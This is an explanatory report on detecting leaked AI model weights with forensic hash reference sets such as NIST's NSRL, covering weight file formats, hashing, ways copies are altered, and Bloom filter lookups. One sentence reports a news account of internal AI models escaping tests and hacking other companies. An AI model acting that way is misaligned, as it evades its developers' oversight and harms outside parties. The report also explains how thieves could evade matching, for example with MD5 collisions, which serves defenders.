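# Detecting leaked AI model weights with reference sets of known files

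## Weight files, hashes and leaked copies

Known-file matching is a digital forensics technique for identifying the files on a computer drive. An examiner runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short value, and looks up that value in a reference set, which is a database of hashes of known files with information on where each file came from. The best-known reference set is the US National Software Reference Library. Investigators use these sets to skip ordinary system files and find the files they are searching for. The method might also find stolen AI models, because a trained model is stored on disk as ordinary files.

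A thief would want the model's weights, which RAND, a US research organisation, defined in 2024 as the learnable parameters "that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". They are numbers, often many billions of them. Training them is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's permission. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights with the know-how behind them. Know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas a developer can isolate weights as "discrete digital artifacts". Weights are a candidate for file matching because a file, unlike an idea, has a hash.

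### What a weight file holds

A weight file holds some or all of a model's weights, with a header that describes them. The weights come in named arrays called tensors. One tensor may hold the table that turns words into lists of numbers, and each of the model's layers has several more.

In 2025, two file formats, safetensors and GGUF, took up more than 90% of the storage used by public language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*).

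*Crate safetensors*, the format's documentation on Docs.rs, describes the layout of a safetensors file. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N. The next N bytes hold the header, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. The rest of the file is raw numbers. For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and a pair of offsets that mark where the tensor's values begin and end.

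The header of a small language model, printed in a tutorial on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, shows how these entries fit together. The first tensor, "model.embed_tokens.weight", has the type F32 (4 bytes per number) and the shape 49,152 by 576. It therefore needs 49,152 × 576 × 4 = 113,246,208 bytes, which matches its offsets of 0 and 113,246,208. The next tensor holds 576 numbers, or 2,304 bytes, and runs from 113,246,208 to 113,248,512.

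The offsets count from the start of the data, not the start of the file, so someone can lengthen the header without changing any weight or offset. The format allows extra spaces at the end of the header. Adding eight spaces leaves the model unchanged, but it changes bytes at the front of the file and moves the weight data eight bytes further along.

The data section consists of what mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* calls "flat arrays", in which the rows of each matrix follow one another in a single run of numbers. No label separates one tensor from the next. An examiner who recovers a piece from the middle of a deleted file, without its header, cannot tell directly which model or layer the numbers belong to.

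GGUF is the usual format for quantised models, whose weights take fewer bits than the originals. Its specification, in Debian's copy of *gguf.md*, describes a similar layout. The file opens with the four letters "GGUF", a version number and two counts. Next come descriptive fields, such as the model's name, author and licence, and possibly the name of the person who quantised it. An entry for each tensor then gives its name, dimensions, type and offset. The tensor data comes last, with padding so that each tensor starts at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, 32 by default. The descriptive fields help identify an unaltered file, but anyone can edit them, so an investigator has to look at the weights.

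The specification lists 32 number types, 24 of them quantised. It calls for stored data to be "close or identical to the data in the original model file", but data that is only close will have a different cryptographic hash.

Wang and colleagues report that bf16 is the most common format by volume among unquantised models. A bf16 number has 16 bits: 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 7 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. With so few bits for the digits, the possible values are already coarsely spaced, and the next bf16 number above 1 is 1.0078125.

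At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 65 billion weights takes up 130 gigabytes. Developers usually divide a model of that size into several files, called shards. The GGUF specification has a naming rule for shards and gives the example "Grok-100B-v1.0-Q4_0-00003-of-00009.gguf", which is the third shard of nine. Developers choose where to split the model for convenience, and the choice doesn't affect how the model runs.

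### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data. Changing any bit of the data changes the hash unpredictably. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits for any input, whether one letter or a 130-gigabyte file. People usually write the result as 64 hexadecimal digits.

Computers store the characters "0" and "1" as 00110000 and 00110001, which differ in one bit. Their SHA-256 hashes begin 5feceb66 and 6b86b273. These beginnings differ in 14 of their 32 bits, while two random values would differ in 16 on average, so a reader can't tell from the hashes that the inputs were nearly identical.

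If one bit in a 130-gigabyte weight file changes, the new hash has no visible relation to the old one, and a lookup treats the file as unknown. Exact matching identifies data by equality of hashes, so it cannot detect that two files are nearly identical.

How far an examiner can trust a match depends on two properties of the hash function. It has collision resistance if nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash, and second-preimage resistance if nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash as a given one. Finding a collision is easier because the attacker can choose both inputs. For an ideal 256-bit hash, finding a collision takes around 2^128 attempts, while finding a second preimage takes around 2^256.

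The gap matters in practice because researchers have produced collisions for MD5 since 2004 and for SHA-1 since 2017, but nobody has shown a practical second-preimage attack on either. Suppose someone wants to frame a company by planting a harmless file whose hash matches a developer's weights. The developer has already fixed the weights, so the forger needs a second preimage, and there is no known practical way to produce one even for MD5. A collision would help only someone who could also influence the original file, such as an insider who prepared both files in advance. SHA-256 protects against that attack too, because it has no publicly known collision.

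Accidental matches between different files are not a serious concern. Wang and colleagues counted 5,688,779 files in Hugging Face's model repositories. If all of them were different, the chance that any two would share a SHA-256 hash would be about 1 in 2^212.

None of this protects against a thief who wants to avoid a match. The thief doesn't need to break the hash function, because changing a single bit of the file gives it a different hash.

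Many people who copy popular models upload them again unchanged, though. Wang and colleagues hashed those files whole and found that 1,182,818 of them, about a fifth, were exact duplicates. A third of the repositories contained at least one. The duplicates made up only 8.2% of the bytes, so they were smaller than average, and some were probably settings files rather than weights. These are also public models, whose users have no reason to hide anything. Still, the figures suggest that a search for whole files would catch a careless copier.

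### Four ways to alter a copy

A more careful copier, or one who just wants the model to run on different hardware, will alter the files. Four alterations matter here.

Re-sharding divides a model's tensors among files differently, and conversion rewrites them in another format, for instance from safetensors to GGUF. Both change the files but can leave the numbers inside unchanged.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, either on examples of the desired answers or by reinforcement learning, which uses a score for each attempt to guide the changes. Depending on the method, it changes some or nearly all of the stored values. Sometimes it produces a small separate file, called an adapter, which holds only the adjustments and works only with the original weights. In a random sample of 1,742 repositories, Wang and colleagues found 388 adapters, which took up 0.09% of the sample's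 storage. An investigator who finds an adapter may also find the original weights stored with it, unchanged.

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits by rounding them more coarsely. A 4-bit code can take 16 values, compared with 65,536 possible bit patterns for a bf16 number.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture into one model. The simplest method averages corresponding values. If a weight is 0.50 in one parent and 0.30 in the other, it is 0.40 in the merged model, which matches neither parent.

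A derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights, with or without the owner's permission. Most open models are derivatives. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, 99.64% of the total. No comparable count exists for stolen weights, but the tools for making derivatives are free, and a thief can use them as easily as anyone else.

An investigator has a suspect drive and hashes of the original weights, and wants to know whether the drive contains a copy or a derivative of those weights. We assume the investigator can read the drive, since encryption with an unknown key would end the search. The investigator may well have only the hashes, because a developer can give those to the police or a cloud company at little risk, while sharing the weights themselves would be much riskier.

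An investigator who has only hashes will find a match if the drive still holds an exact copy of some piece of data that the developer hashed beforehand. That piece could be a whole file, a chunk of a file, a fixed-size block of the disk or a single tensor. An alteration that removes every match for one kind of piece may leave many for another. An investigator who also has the original weights can measure how similar two models are, as well as check for exact matches.

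### The LLaMA leak and the record since

The best-known leak of weights shows how soon altered copies can appear. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, only to approved researchers. By early March users of online message boards were claiming that the model had leaked. According to Reuters' *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (2023), Meta said on 6 March that it would keep releasing its tools to researchers and conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

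Meta would not confirm that the circulating files were real, but researchers who had downloaded them told The Verge that they were (*Meta AI language model LLaMA leak online misuse*, 2023). One of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched. This was an easy case for an investigator because the copy was unaltered and the original was available for comparison.

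Detection soon became harder. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a laptop. Users following its instructions converted Meta's files to another format, an ancestor of GGUF, and then quantised the weights to 4 bits. Each step produces files whose hashes differ from the originals'. Three days later a group at Stanford presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that it had fine-tuned for less than $600. So within a week of Meta's statement, hobbyists could convert, quantise and fine-tune the weights. Checking files against a reference set of Meta's originals would have found the first downloads but missed much of what people made from them.

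Few leaks of this kind are publicly known. Another followed in January 2024, when a quantised model by the French company Mistral appeared online under the name Miqu. There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft or leak of a frontier model's weights (those of one of the most capable models of its time) in 2025 or 2026. Headlines can give a different impression because journalists and officials also use "theft" and "leak" for several other things.

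One of these is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), calls the same practice "theft". Distillation does not copy the original's weights, though, so the new model's files will not match a reference set of the original's hashes. The same entry also records an actual leak, but it was of 500,000 lines of source code from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, not of a model.

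Other cases involve access to a model or to company secrets. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that outsiders had got into a restricted model, Claude Mythos, by guessing its location. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond one outside vendor's systems (*Anthropic Mythos unauthorized users access security*, 2026). Using a model on someone else's computer does not give the user its weight files. In October prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, which would be theft of know-how (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, 2026). The "escape" in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) refers to models that broke out of internal tests and hacked other companies. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging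 Face (OpenAI, 2026) mentions stolen test answers but no stolen weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a competent thief would keep quiet and the victim may not notice the theft or may prefer not to disclose it.

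## How a reference set of known files is built

The National Software Reference Library (NSRL) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST began the project in 1999 at the request of the FBI and two other government bodies and released its first hashes in 2001, according to Mead's 2006 NIST paper, *Unique File Identification in the National Software Reference Library*. The library consists of a collection of software, a database with details of every file in that software, and a smaller public database called the Reference Data Set (RDS). Examiners load the RDS into their tools.

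### From a software package to a hash

The RDS includes models.dat, a file that comes with HP's printer and scanner software. NIST had to obtain software containing the file before listing it. According to NIST's *NSRL Frequently Asked Questions*, the staff buy most of the software, try to get everything on the major retailers' bestseller lists, and take requests from the police. *Database of Software “Fingerprints” Expands to Include Mobile Apps*, a 2016 NIST news release, gives more emphasis to donations from publishers and to free software. NIST keeps original discs in an evidence locker and downloads on secure servers so that it can produce the source of any hash in court.

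Next, NIST extracts the files inside an installer layer by layer, since some of them contain further files. It also lists files that appear only when someone installs the program.

NIST then hashes each file with MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256. It also computes a CRC-32, an older error-checking code with only about 4.3 billion possible values. In early 2006 the library held about 35 million files, nearly 11 million of them distinct. Among those, more than 10,000 pairs should share a CRC-32 by chance. Mead found many CRC-32 collisions, but none for MD5 or SHA-1.

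Because so many packages share files, NIST stores one copy of each different file and numbers the copies in order of arrival. File 12,345,678, for example, is stored at "012/345/012345678", according to NIST's *NSRL Unique File Corpus* (2016). Storing the files is expensive, but it lets NIST compute new kinds of hash later. The RDS of 2006 had no SHA-256 values, and NIST could add them only because it still had the files.

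The last step is to record where the file came from. The entry for models.dat on metalookup, a public site for looking up hashes, lists its name, its size of 1,284,383 bytes, its hashes and an RDS package number, 293681. In the RDS, the package number links the file to the product's name, version, maker, language, operating system and application type. For example, metalookup's record for a file from Caine Linux 3.0 lists the application type as "Forensic Toolkit".

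### The published database

For two decades NIST published the RDS as text files. The current format, RDSv3, is an SQLite database, a single file that users can search with queries. NSRL's *Reference Dataset Version 3* (2023) describes its tables. Besides the hashes and product details, each entry has the file's path within the package, the file it was extracted from, and how many layers deep it was.

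NIST publishes four sets: Modern (for current PCs), Legacy (for old ones), Android and iOS. It releases each in full every March. Every quarter it also publishes a "delta", a list of commands that insert, change and delete entries to bring the last full release up to date. Users have to run these commands on an unaltered copy of the database, so an examiner who wants to edit the set needs a second copy. NIST's *Current RDS Hash Sets* (2026) lists 2026.06.1, a delta to the full release 2026.03.1, as the newest release in June 2026. NIST no longer publishes the text format but gives instructions for recreating it.

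The RDS is very large, but its published totals overstate how many different files it covers. NIST reported that it grew from half a billion records in August 2019 to more than a billion in March 2022. That month, NIST published the Modern set in both the old and new formats from the same source data, with 209,064,705 hashes in the old format and 552,038,839 in the new one.

NSRL's *RDSv3 FAQs* (2025) explains that most of the extra 343 million entries are repeats. If a package held the same file in two folders, the old format listed the file once, but the new format lists it twice because it records the path. NIST also offers a "minimal" database without these repeats, which is enough for an examiner who only wants to know whether a hash is in the set.

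The NSRL set is also large because it lists parts of larger files as separate entries, which has drawn criticism. Hexacorn's *Analysing NSRL data set for fun and because… curious*, a 2022 post on a computer security blog, examined 192,677,750 entries in the old format. Nearly 45 million were .class files, which are compiled pieces of Java programs and usually sit inside a larger archive. More than 1.2 million were named ".text", which is the name of the section within a program file that holds its instructions.

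According to Hexacorn's *Analysing NSRL data set for fun and because… curious, Part 3*, the number of ".text" entries had reached 7,850,139 by the March 2023 release, though the change of format probably accounts for some of the growth. Hexacorn estimated that nearly 30% of the entries in the old format were internal pieces of this kind. The estimate is rough because it counts every name that begins with a dot. These entries make the set bigger and slower to search, but they don't cause false matches, because a hash of ".text" will never match a file on a user's drive unless the examiner's software takes program files apart in the same way. Hexacorn still recommends the RDS.

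For weights, hashes of internal pieces could be the most useful entries in the set, since a tensor's hash might still match after re-sharding. These hashes can only be matched if the examiner's software opens the suspect's weight files and hashes the tensors inside them.

### "Known" does not mean "harmless"

Examiners mostly use the RDS to discard files. A standard installation of Windows 2000 came with over 4,000 images, for example, and an examiner looking for photographs has no reason to open any of them. A file in the RDS is not necessarily safe, since the RDS also covers password crackers, keystroke loggers and programs for hiding messages inside other files. NIST considers its entries neither "known good" nor "known bad", because the same tool may be innocent in one case and evidence in another. Examiners can use the application type to decide which products matter to them.

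Sorting files by product can cause false alerts. Several investigators told NIST that their software had flagged ten or so "hacker files" on a computer. According to NIST, someone had marked every file in certain hacking packages as suspicious, including common files that ordinary programs also use. When only a handful of these alerts appear, they are very likely false.

The same thing could easily happen with AI models. A stolen model's folder contains a licence, some settings and perhaps a tokeniser file, which tells the program how to split text into pieces. If the developer took any of these from an open model, thousands of people may have the same file. Someone compiling hashes of a stolen model should therefore include only the weights, or at least mark the other files as weak evidence.

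Investigators sometimes use the RDS to find files rather than discard them. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in 2014, the FBI asked NIST for the hashes of all its flight simulator files, hoping to learn which routes the pilot might have practised. NIST added more than 120,000 map-related files to the library to help. Mead also suggested in 2006 that matches could show whether a computer held unlicensed proprietary software. A search for stolen weights would be similar, except that NIST would not have the originals.

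### Sets of contraband files

The RDS contains no hashes of child abuse images. US law prevents NIST from handling the images, and NIST's policy is to list a file only if it has the original. Police forces and charities therefore compile separate sets.

HashKeeper, one of the older reference sets, was run by the US National Drug Intelligence Center. Its hashes came mostly from police officers who had found the files on suspects' computers. It could cover material that NIST could not, but nobody could trace a hash back to an original file. NIST considers HashKeeper's data useful for investigations but not generally admissible in a US court.

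The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, checks its files more thoroughly. A trained assessor looks at every image or video and grades it under UK law before the IWF's software creates the hash. A separate quality team, under a different director, checks the grading. According to its *All-time hash data*, the IWF's list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 317,101 from that year.

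The checking matters because police databases contain a lot of legal material. In 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which UK police forces use. A significant proportion did not qualify as criminal, according to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. In some cases assessors could not be sure the image showed a child. Anyone compiling hashes of stolen models from seized computers would face a similar problem, because a suspect's drive may hold dozens of open models alongside a stolen one.

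Other groups have built reference sets for other material. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps websites remove terrorist content, reports in *Understanding Hash List Sizes* that it has an archive of 53,990 verified files and has used it to hash 213,512 pieces of content.

Access to contraband sets is usually restricted. The IWF gives its list to members, 54 of which subscribed to it in 2025, and shares its data with the police through CAID. *Hash databases (NSRL and alert lists)*, the manual for the forensic program Foruster, explains that police forces, unlike NIST, do not publish their working lists. The program lets users load the RDS and then add their own "suspicious" and "evidence" lists.

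The two kinds of set work well together. NIST's *Non-RDS Hash Sets* includes details of 636,272 ordinary multimedia files in a format that CAID tools can read, so that investigators can exclude those files. A search for stolen weights would benefit from the same arrangement, with a public set of open models to exclude and a restricted set of stolen ones to look for.

### Does the RDS list any model weights?

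There is no good evidence that the RDS covers the weights of large language models. None of the 30 most common file extensions in Hexacorn's 2022 count is specific to weights. The count includes 557,524 files ending in .bin, an extension used for many older weight files, but also for firmware and many other kinds of data. File names are no more reliable than extensions. Models.dat, despite its name, belongs to a printer. A file on metalookup called model.onnx is in a format for AI models, but it is a 222-byte test file, and the RDS isn't listed as a source in its record.

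NIST's database probably contains some small models, because phone apps often include one for recognising faces or handwriting, and NIST unpacks the apps it collects. Anyone with the full database could check for language models by searching the extension column for "safetensors" and "gguf".

NIST's policy requires it to have a copy of a file before adding it to the RDS, so the RDS cannot include a frontier model's unreleased weights. Searching for those weights requires a separate reference set.

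### Who would supply the hashes of weights

Before a leak, only the developer can hash its weights, since nobody else has them. It could give a copy to a body like NIST, which would then vouch for the hashes independently. But a developer worried about theft is unlikely to take that risk.

The realistic alternative is for the developer to compute the hashes and hand over only those. As with HashKeeper, whoever receives the list has to take the developer's word for what the hashes represent. The developer can make up for this by keeping the weights and letting an outsider check them. NIST already has a suitable procedure for the files in its library. It doesn't lend them out, but researchers can submit a program, which NIST staff review and then run on the files on a computer with no outside connection. The researchers receive only the results. A court's expert could test a developer's weights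 on similar terms.

After a public leak, anyone can download the files and hash them. Someone still has to confirm that the files are genuine, and the developer whose model leaked may refuse to do so, as Meta did with LLaMA.

### What the set should contain

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. A thief might take the final checkpoint, or an earlier one from a poorly protected server. Even a few more training steps change many of the weights, so a reference set that covers only the released model could miss a stolen earlier checkpoint.

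Hashes take up very little space. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 65 billion weights and divides each into 30 shards. In bf16, the checkpoints would fill 130 terabytes, but their 30,000 SHA-256 hashes, at 32 bytes each, would fit in less than a megabyte. The developer therefore has little reason to leave any file out. It should also include the forms of the model that it uses to serve customers, which may have different shards or number formats from the training copies, and it could prepare quantised versions and hash those in advance. Storing the weights costs much more than storing the hashes. If the developer deletes an old checkpoint, its hash can still provide a lead, but nobody can check the hash against the checkpoint again.

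The set also needs hashes from more than one function. Foruster compares only MD5 and SHA-1 values, so it could not use a list of SHA-256 hashes.

NIST has published hashes of just the first 4,096 bytes of about 13 million files. This shortcut would not work for detecting leaked weights, because in a safetensors file from a large model, those bytes hold only the start of the header. Two unrelated models with the same architecture can have the same bytes there, so a match would not show that they share any weights.

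Labels need checking too. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, used the public checkpoints of a model called Pythia-2.8B. The researchers hashed the weights in every file and required each checkpoint in a series to have a different hash. The checkpoints failed this test. A widely copied version of the model contained the same weights, byte for byte, as a different version of Pythia-2.8B at the same training step. The two versions had different labels, so nobody could have spotted the error from the file names. A developer could run this test whenever it adds a checkpoint to the set.

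Much of the information that NIST records has an obvious counterpart for weights:

| In the RDS | In a set for weights |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Model and checkpoint |
| Maker | Developer, and the person who computed the hash |
| File name and size | The same, plus file format and number format |
| The file that an entry came out of | The checkpoint that a shard belongs to, or the shard that a tensor came from |
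| No equivalent | Places with permission to hold a copy |

The link between a piece and its source matters most. Without it, an examiner who matches one shard will know that it is in the reference set but not which other shards to look for. IETF's *hashlookup format* (2022), a draft standard for sharing records of known files, has optional "parents" and "children" fields that would store this link.

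A file's path would be less useful in a reference set of model weights than in one for ordinary software. Murtuza (2026) examined three popular programs for running language models on a personal computer in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*. Ollama and LM Studio have their own default folders for models, but llama.cpp has no standard location, and users put the files where they like. Murtuza found almost no earlier academic work on what these programs leave behind. According to Binalyze's *ai models*, one forensic tool now records the name, revision and size of models on a computer, and the source of each hash. A weight set with matching fields would be easier to search.

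The RDS has no equivalent of the list of permitted places because most software is on sale to anyone. A secret model may have legitimate copies outside the developer's offices, for instance at a cloud company, and finding one there would not be a sign of theft.

### What a published hash gives away

Nobody can recover the weights from their hash, because the only method is to guess the data, hash the guess and compare, and guessing 130 gigabytes of trained numbers is infeasible.

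Hashes can reveal predictable data. If a tensor contains only zeros, an outsider could hash longer and longer runs of zeros until one matched, which would reveal the tensor's size and hence a detail of the model's design. Tensor hashes also show when two models share a tensor. Competitors could see, without having the weights, if a company's new model had the same tensor hashes as its old one or as somebody else's open model.

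The information published with the hashes can reveal more than the hashes themselves. Anyone who knows a model's total size and number format can work out how many weights it has, which many developers keep secret. A list of checkpoints with dates would show how long the training took. A public version of the set should probably contain only hashes.

Even bare hashes, if public, would help a thief sell the model, because a buyer could use them to check that the files were genuine. The thief could also use them to test whether a disguised copy still matched. This hardly matters for whole-file hashes, since any change to a file avoids a match, but tensor hashes would show the thief exactly which tensors still needed changing.

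These are good reasons to treat the set more like a police list than like the RDS, and to give it only to investigators and companies that agree to keep it private. A lookup service would avoid handing out the list at all. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, runs a public one that covers the whole RDS. But investigators would have to send hashes from the suspect's drive to whoever ran the service, which may not be acceptable in a criminal case. Foruster, by contrast, does all its comparisons offline.

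The developer could also use keyed hashes, which mix a secret key into the calculation. Anyone who obtained the list without the key could not test a file against it. But the investigator would need the key, and software that only supports ordinary hashes would have to be changed.

If the list is secret, people may worry that the developer added entries after seeing the suspect's files. To rule this out, the developer can publish a hash of the whole list on the day it is finished. The hash would reveal nothing about the entries, but if the developer later showed the list to a court, anyone could use the hash to confirm that the list had not changed. NIST publishes a similar hash for each RDS database so that users can check their copies.

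Once a model has leaked publicly, the developer would do better to publish the file hashes of the leaked version and keep the rest of the set private, because buyers no longer need those hashes to find a genuine copy and websites need them to block uploads.

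## How the files on a drive are matched against the set

Suppose the police have seized a computer and have a list of hashes from a developer whose model was stolen. A 2022 NIST review, *Digital Investigation Techniques*, describes the general procedure for examining a drive, and most of it works unchanged for weight files.

### From the drive to a list of hashes

The examiner first connects the drive through a write blocker, a device that stops commands that would change the drive's contents. Without one, starting the computer could change the dates on some files. Imaging software then makes a copy, called an image, of every byte on the drive, including the space that no current file occupies.

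The examiner also hashes the image as a whole, so that anyone can check later whether it has changed. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Forensic Use of Hash Values and Associated Hash Algorithms* (2018) covers both this use of hashes and the identification of files. The two uses are separate because an examiner can't tell from an image's hash which files the image contains.

Solid-state drives complicate the check. When a user deletes a file, the operating system may send the drive a TRIM command, which marks the file's space as unused. The drive can erase that space later, even behind a write blocker, so two images of the same drive may have different hashes even though nobody has tampered with it. A server that runs large models may also spread each file over several drives. The examiner then has to image all of them and reassemble the files.

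Next, forensic software reads the file system, the drive's record of its files and where their contents are stored. If the software doesn't support that file system, it may treat the whole area as empty space and list no files. A good search also covers the recycle bin and the backup snapshots that some Windows systems make automatically.

The software then reads each file from beginning to end to hash it. Hashing takes little computing power. Wang and colleagues hashed whole files at 6.5 gigabytes a second on a 48-core server, faster than most drives can supply data. A hard drive that reads 200 megabytes a second takes about 11 minutes to read a 130-gigabyte model and about 14 hours to read 10 terabytes of files.

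An exact copy of a file is the same size as the original, so if the reference set includes sizes, the examiner can first check the files whose sizes appear in it. Because there are few large weight files, this could find an unaltered copy within minutes.

### Known, notable and unknown files

Every popular forensics package can look up hashes, according to Young, Foster and colleagues (2012). In Autopsy, a free package, the examiner gives each reference set a label, as its *Hash Lookup Module* explains. Files in "known" sets can be ignored, while files in "notable" sets may be signs of suspicious behaviour. A third label, "no change", marks files of a certain type. Files in none of the sets are unknown.

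Examiners can use these labels to remove files from review or to raise an alert. To remove files, they load the RDS as a "known" set and tell the program's other tools to skip any matches. Hansen's *nsrlsvr* describes a program that keeps 40 million RDS hashes in memory so that investigators can discard ordinary files quickly. To raise alerts, examiners load a list of wanted files as a "notable" set, and Autopsy can send a message for each match.

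A search for stolen weights needs alerts, which are much easier to defeat than the removal of known, ordinary files from review. Changing one byte of a file is enough to prevent a match. If the file is an ordinary part of Windows, the examiner only spends a few extra seconds reviewing it, but a changed shard of stolen weights triggers no alert and stays among thousands of unknown files.

Removal is still useful as a second step. Once the software has set aside every file from a known open model, the examiner can concentrate on the remaining large weight files. Some will be private models that the owner trained legitimately, but one could be an altered copy of the stolen model.

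The software should check files against the wanted list before discarding known files. After a leak, someone may upload the stolen files to a public site, and a person compiling hashes of open models may include them by mistake. If the software discarded known files first, it would then discard the stolen files too.

### Bloom filters

A developer's list of whole-file hashes is small enough for any computer to search directly, but a list of hashes of smaller pieces is much longer. A model with 65 billion weights in bf16 fills about 32 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, so 32 checkpoints would produce about a billion hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up 32 gigabytes. An ordinary lookup table would need about twice that much memory, because it works best when half of it is empty.

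A Bloom filter is a compact way to test whether an item might be in a list. *Bloom Filters for Filesystem Forensics* (Bourg, 2006) explains how it works. The filter starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0. To add an item, the software uses k different hash functions to pick k positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To test an item, it computes the item's k positions and checks those bits. If any bit is 0, the item is definitely not in the list, because adding it would have set that bit to 1.

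If all k bits are 1, the item is probably in the list, but other items may have set those bits. The chance of such a false positive depends on how full the filter is. Adding n items means setting a bit kn times, and each time the chance of missing a particular bit is 1 − 1/m. The chance that the bit is still 0 at the end is therefore (1 − 1/m)^(kn), or about e^(−kn/m). A false positive requires all k bits to be 1, so its probability is about:

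(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

*Built for Speed* (White, 2008) gives figures for a filter that NIST considered, with a billion items, 2^35 bits (4 gigabytes) and 16 hash functions. Here kn/m is about 0.466, so about 37.2% of the bits are 1. The probability of a false positive is 0.372^16, or about 1 in 7 million. If a drive has 500,000 files and none of them is in the list, there is about a 7% chance that the filter will wrongly report at least one.

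The examiner can check any file the filter reports against the full list, which may be on a slower disk or held by the developer. Since the filter never misses a listed item, this two-stage search gives the same result as searching the full list.

Smaller filters produce more false positives. CIRCL offers a public filter of about 700 megabytes that covers 298 million hashes of known files, including the RDS. At about 19 bits per hash, its false-positive rate is at best about 1 in 8,000, so it could wrongly match around 60 files on the same drive.

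A Bloom filter also hides the list to some extent. According to a NIST dictionary of algorithms, people can use a filter to test for an item, but recreating the whole collection from it is impractical. A developer could therefore give investigators a filter instead of the hashes themselves. If the filter leaked, though, a thief could use it to check whether disguised copies still match, just as they could with a list of bare hashes.

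An attacker can also cause false positives deliberately. *Practical Applications of Bloom filters to the NIST RDS* (Farrell, Garfinkel and White, 2008) describes tests of filters on 13 million RDS hashes and presents an attack on such filters. In a simple attack, someone could make tiny changes to a few weights near the end of a stolen file, hash the result and repeat until a filter of harmless files reported a match. With the 4-gigabyte filter above, this would take about 7 million attempts on average. Examiners should therefore never discard a weight file because of a Bloom filter match alone.

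### Could two different files share a hash?

The risk of a chance collision is negligible even in a set far larger than Hugging Face's collection. A set of a billion different files contains about 5 × 10^17 pairs. If SHA-256 values behave like random numbers, each pair has a 1 in 2^256 chance (about 8.6 × 10^−78) of sharing a hash. The chance of at least one collision in the set is therefore about 4 × 10^−60.

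An innocent file on the drive is extremely unlikely to match an entry in the set by chance. A million innocent files and a billion entries make 10^15 pairs, so the chance of any accidental match is about 1 in 10^62 with a 256-bit hash, and about 1 in 3 × 10^23 with MD5, which has 128 bits. A false match is much more likely to come from an error in the reference set.

These calculations assume that hashes of real files are spread evenly. Files have internal structure, which could make some hash values more common than others. Mead applied 13 statistical tests to the hashes of 10.5 million files in NIST's library. MD5 and SHA-1 passed all of them, while the older CRC-32 code failed several. Mead did not test SHA-256, but it has no known bias of this kind.

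Forensic examiners still use MD5 and SHA-1, although deliberate collisions are possible for both. *MD5 and SHA-1 Still Used in 2018* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a draft by the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence that calls them "acceptable for integrity verification and file identification". Schneier agrees that this is technically correct, because the known attacks can create two files with the same hash but cannot create a file that matches an existing hash.

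Collisions could still be a problem when the set is used as a list of files to ignore. Mead argued that they did not threaten the RDS because NIST makes all the hashes itself, from software it can trace to the maker or distributor. A set of open models would have to include files from public sites, where anyone can upload. A thief could take a harmless weight file and a stolen one of the same length, and replace a few hundred bytes near the end of each with values computed to give both files the same MD5 hash. The thief would then upload the harmless file and wait for someone to add it to the set. After that, software using MD5 would discard the stolen file as known. The same method works with SHA-1 but takes more computation.

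Autopsy would be vulnerable to this trick because it looks up files only by MD5, although it also calculates SHA-256. An examiner can prevent it by comparing SHA-256 values before discarding any weight file.

No public evidence suggests that SHA-256 has become unsafe for matching files. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of these standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built from hash functions and can use SHA-256, so a practical way to forge a file with a given SHA-256 hash would probably have affected it.

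### How often whole files match

The best evidence on how often people keep weight files unchanged is Wang and colleagues' study of Hugging Face, in which about a fifth of the files were exact duplicates. The duplicates took up 0.97 petabytes of the site's 11.89 and averaged about 820 megabytes, compared with 2.4 gigabytes for the other files. Many users had re-uploaded models such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

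In the researchers' random sample of 1,742 repositories, removing duplicate files saved only 3.8% of the storage.

Neither figure measures the chance of catching a thief, because the study compared all the files on the site with one another, including many that nobody had copied. To estimate the chance of a match, researchers would need to know what share of the people who have a particular model keep its files unchanged. That share is probably higher on private drives than on Hugging Face, because people who download a model just to run it have little reason to upload it again. A thief who expects a search, though, would take more care to avoid a match.

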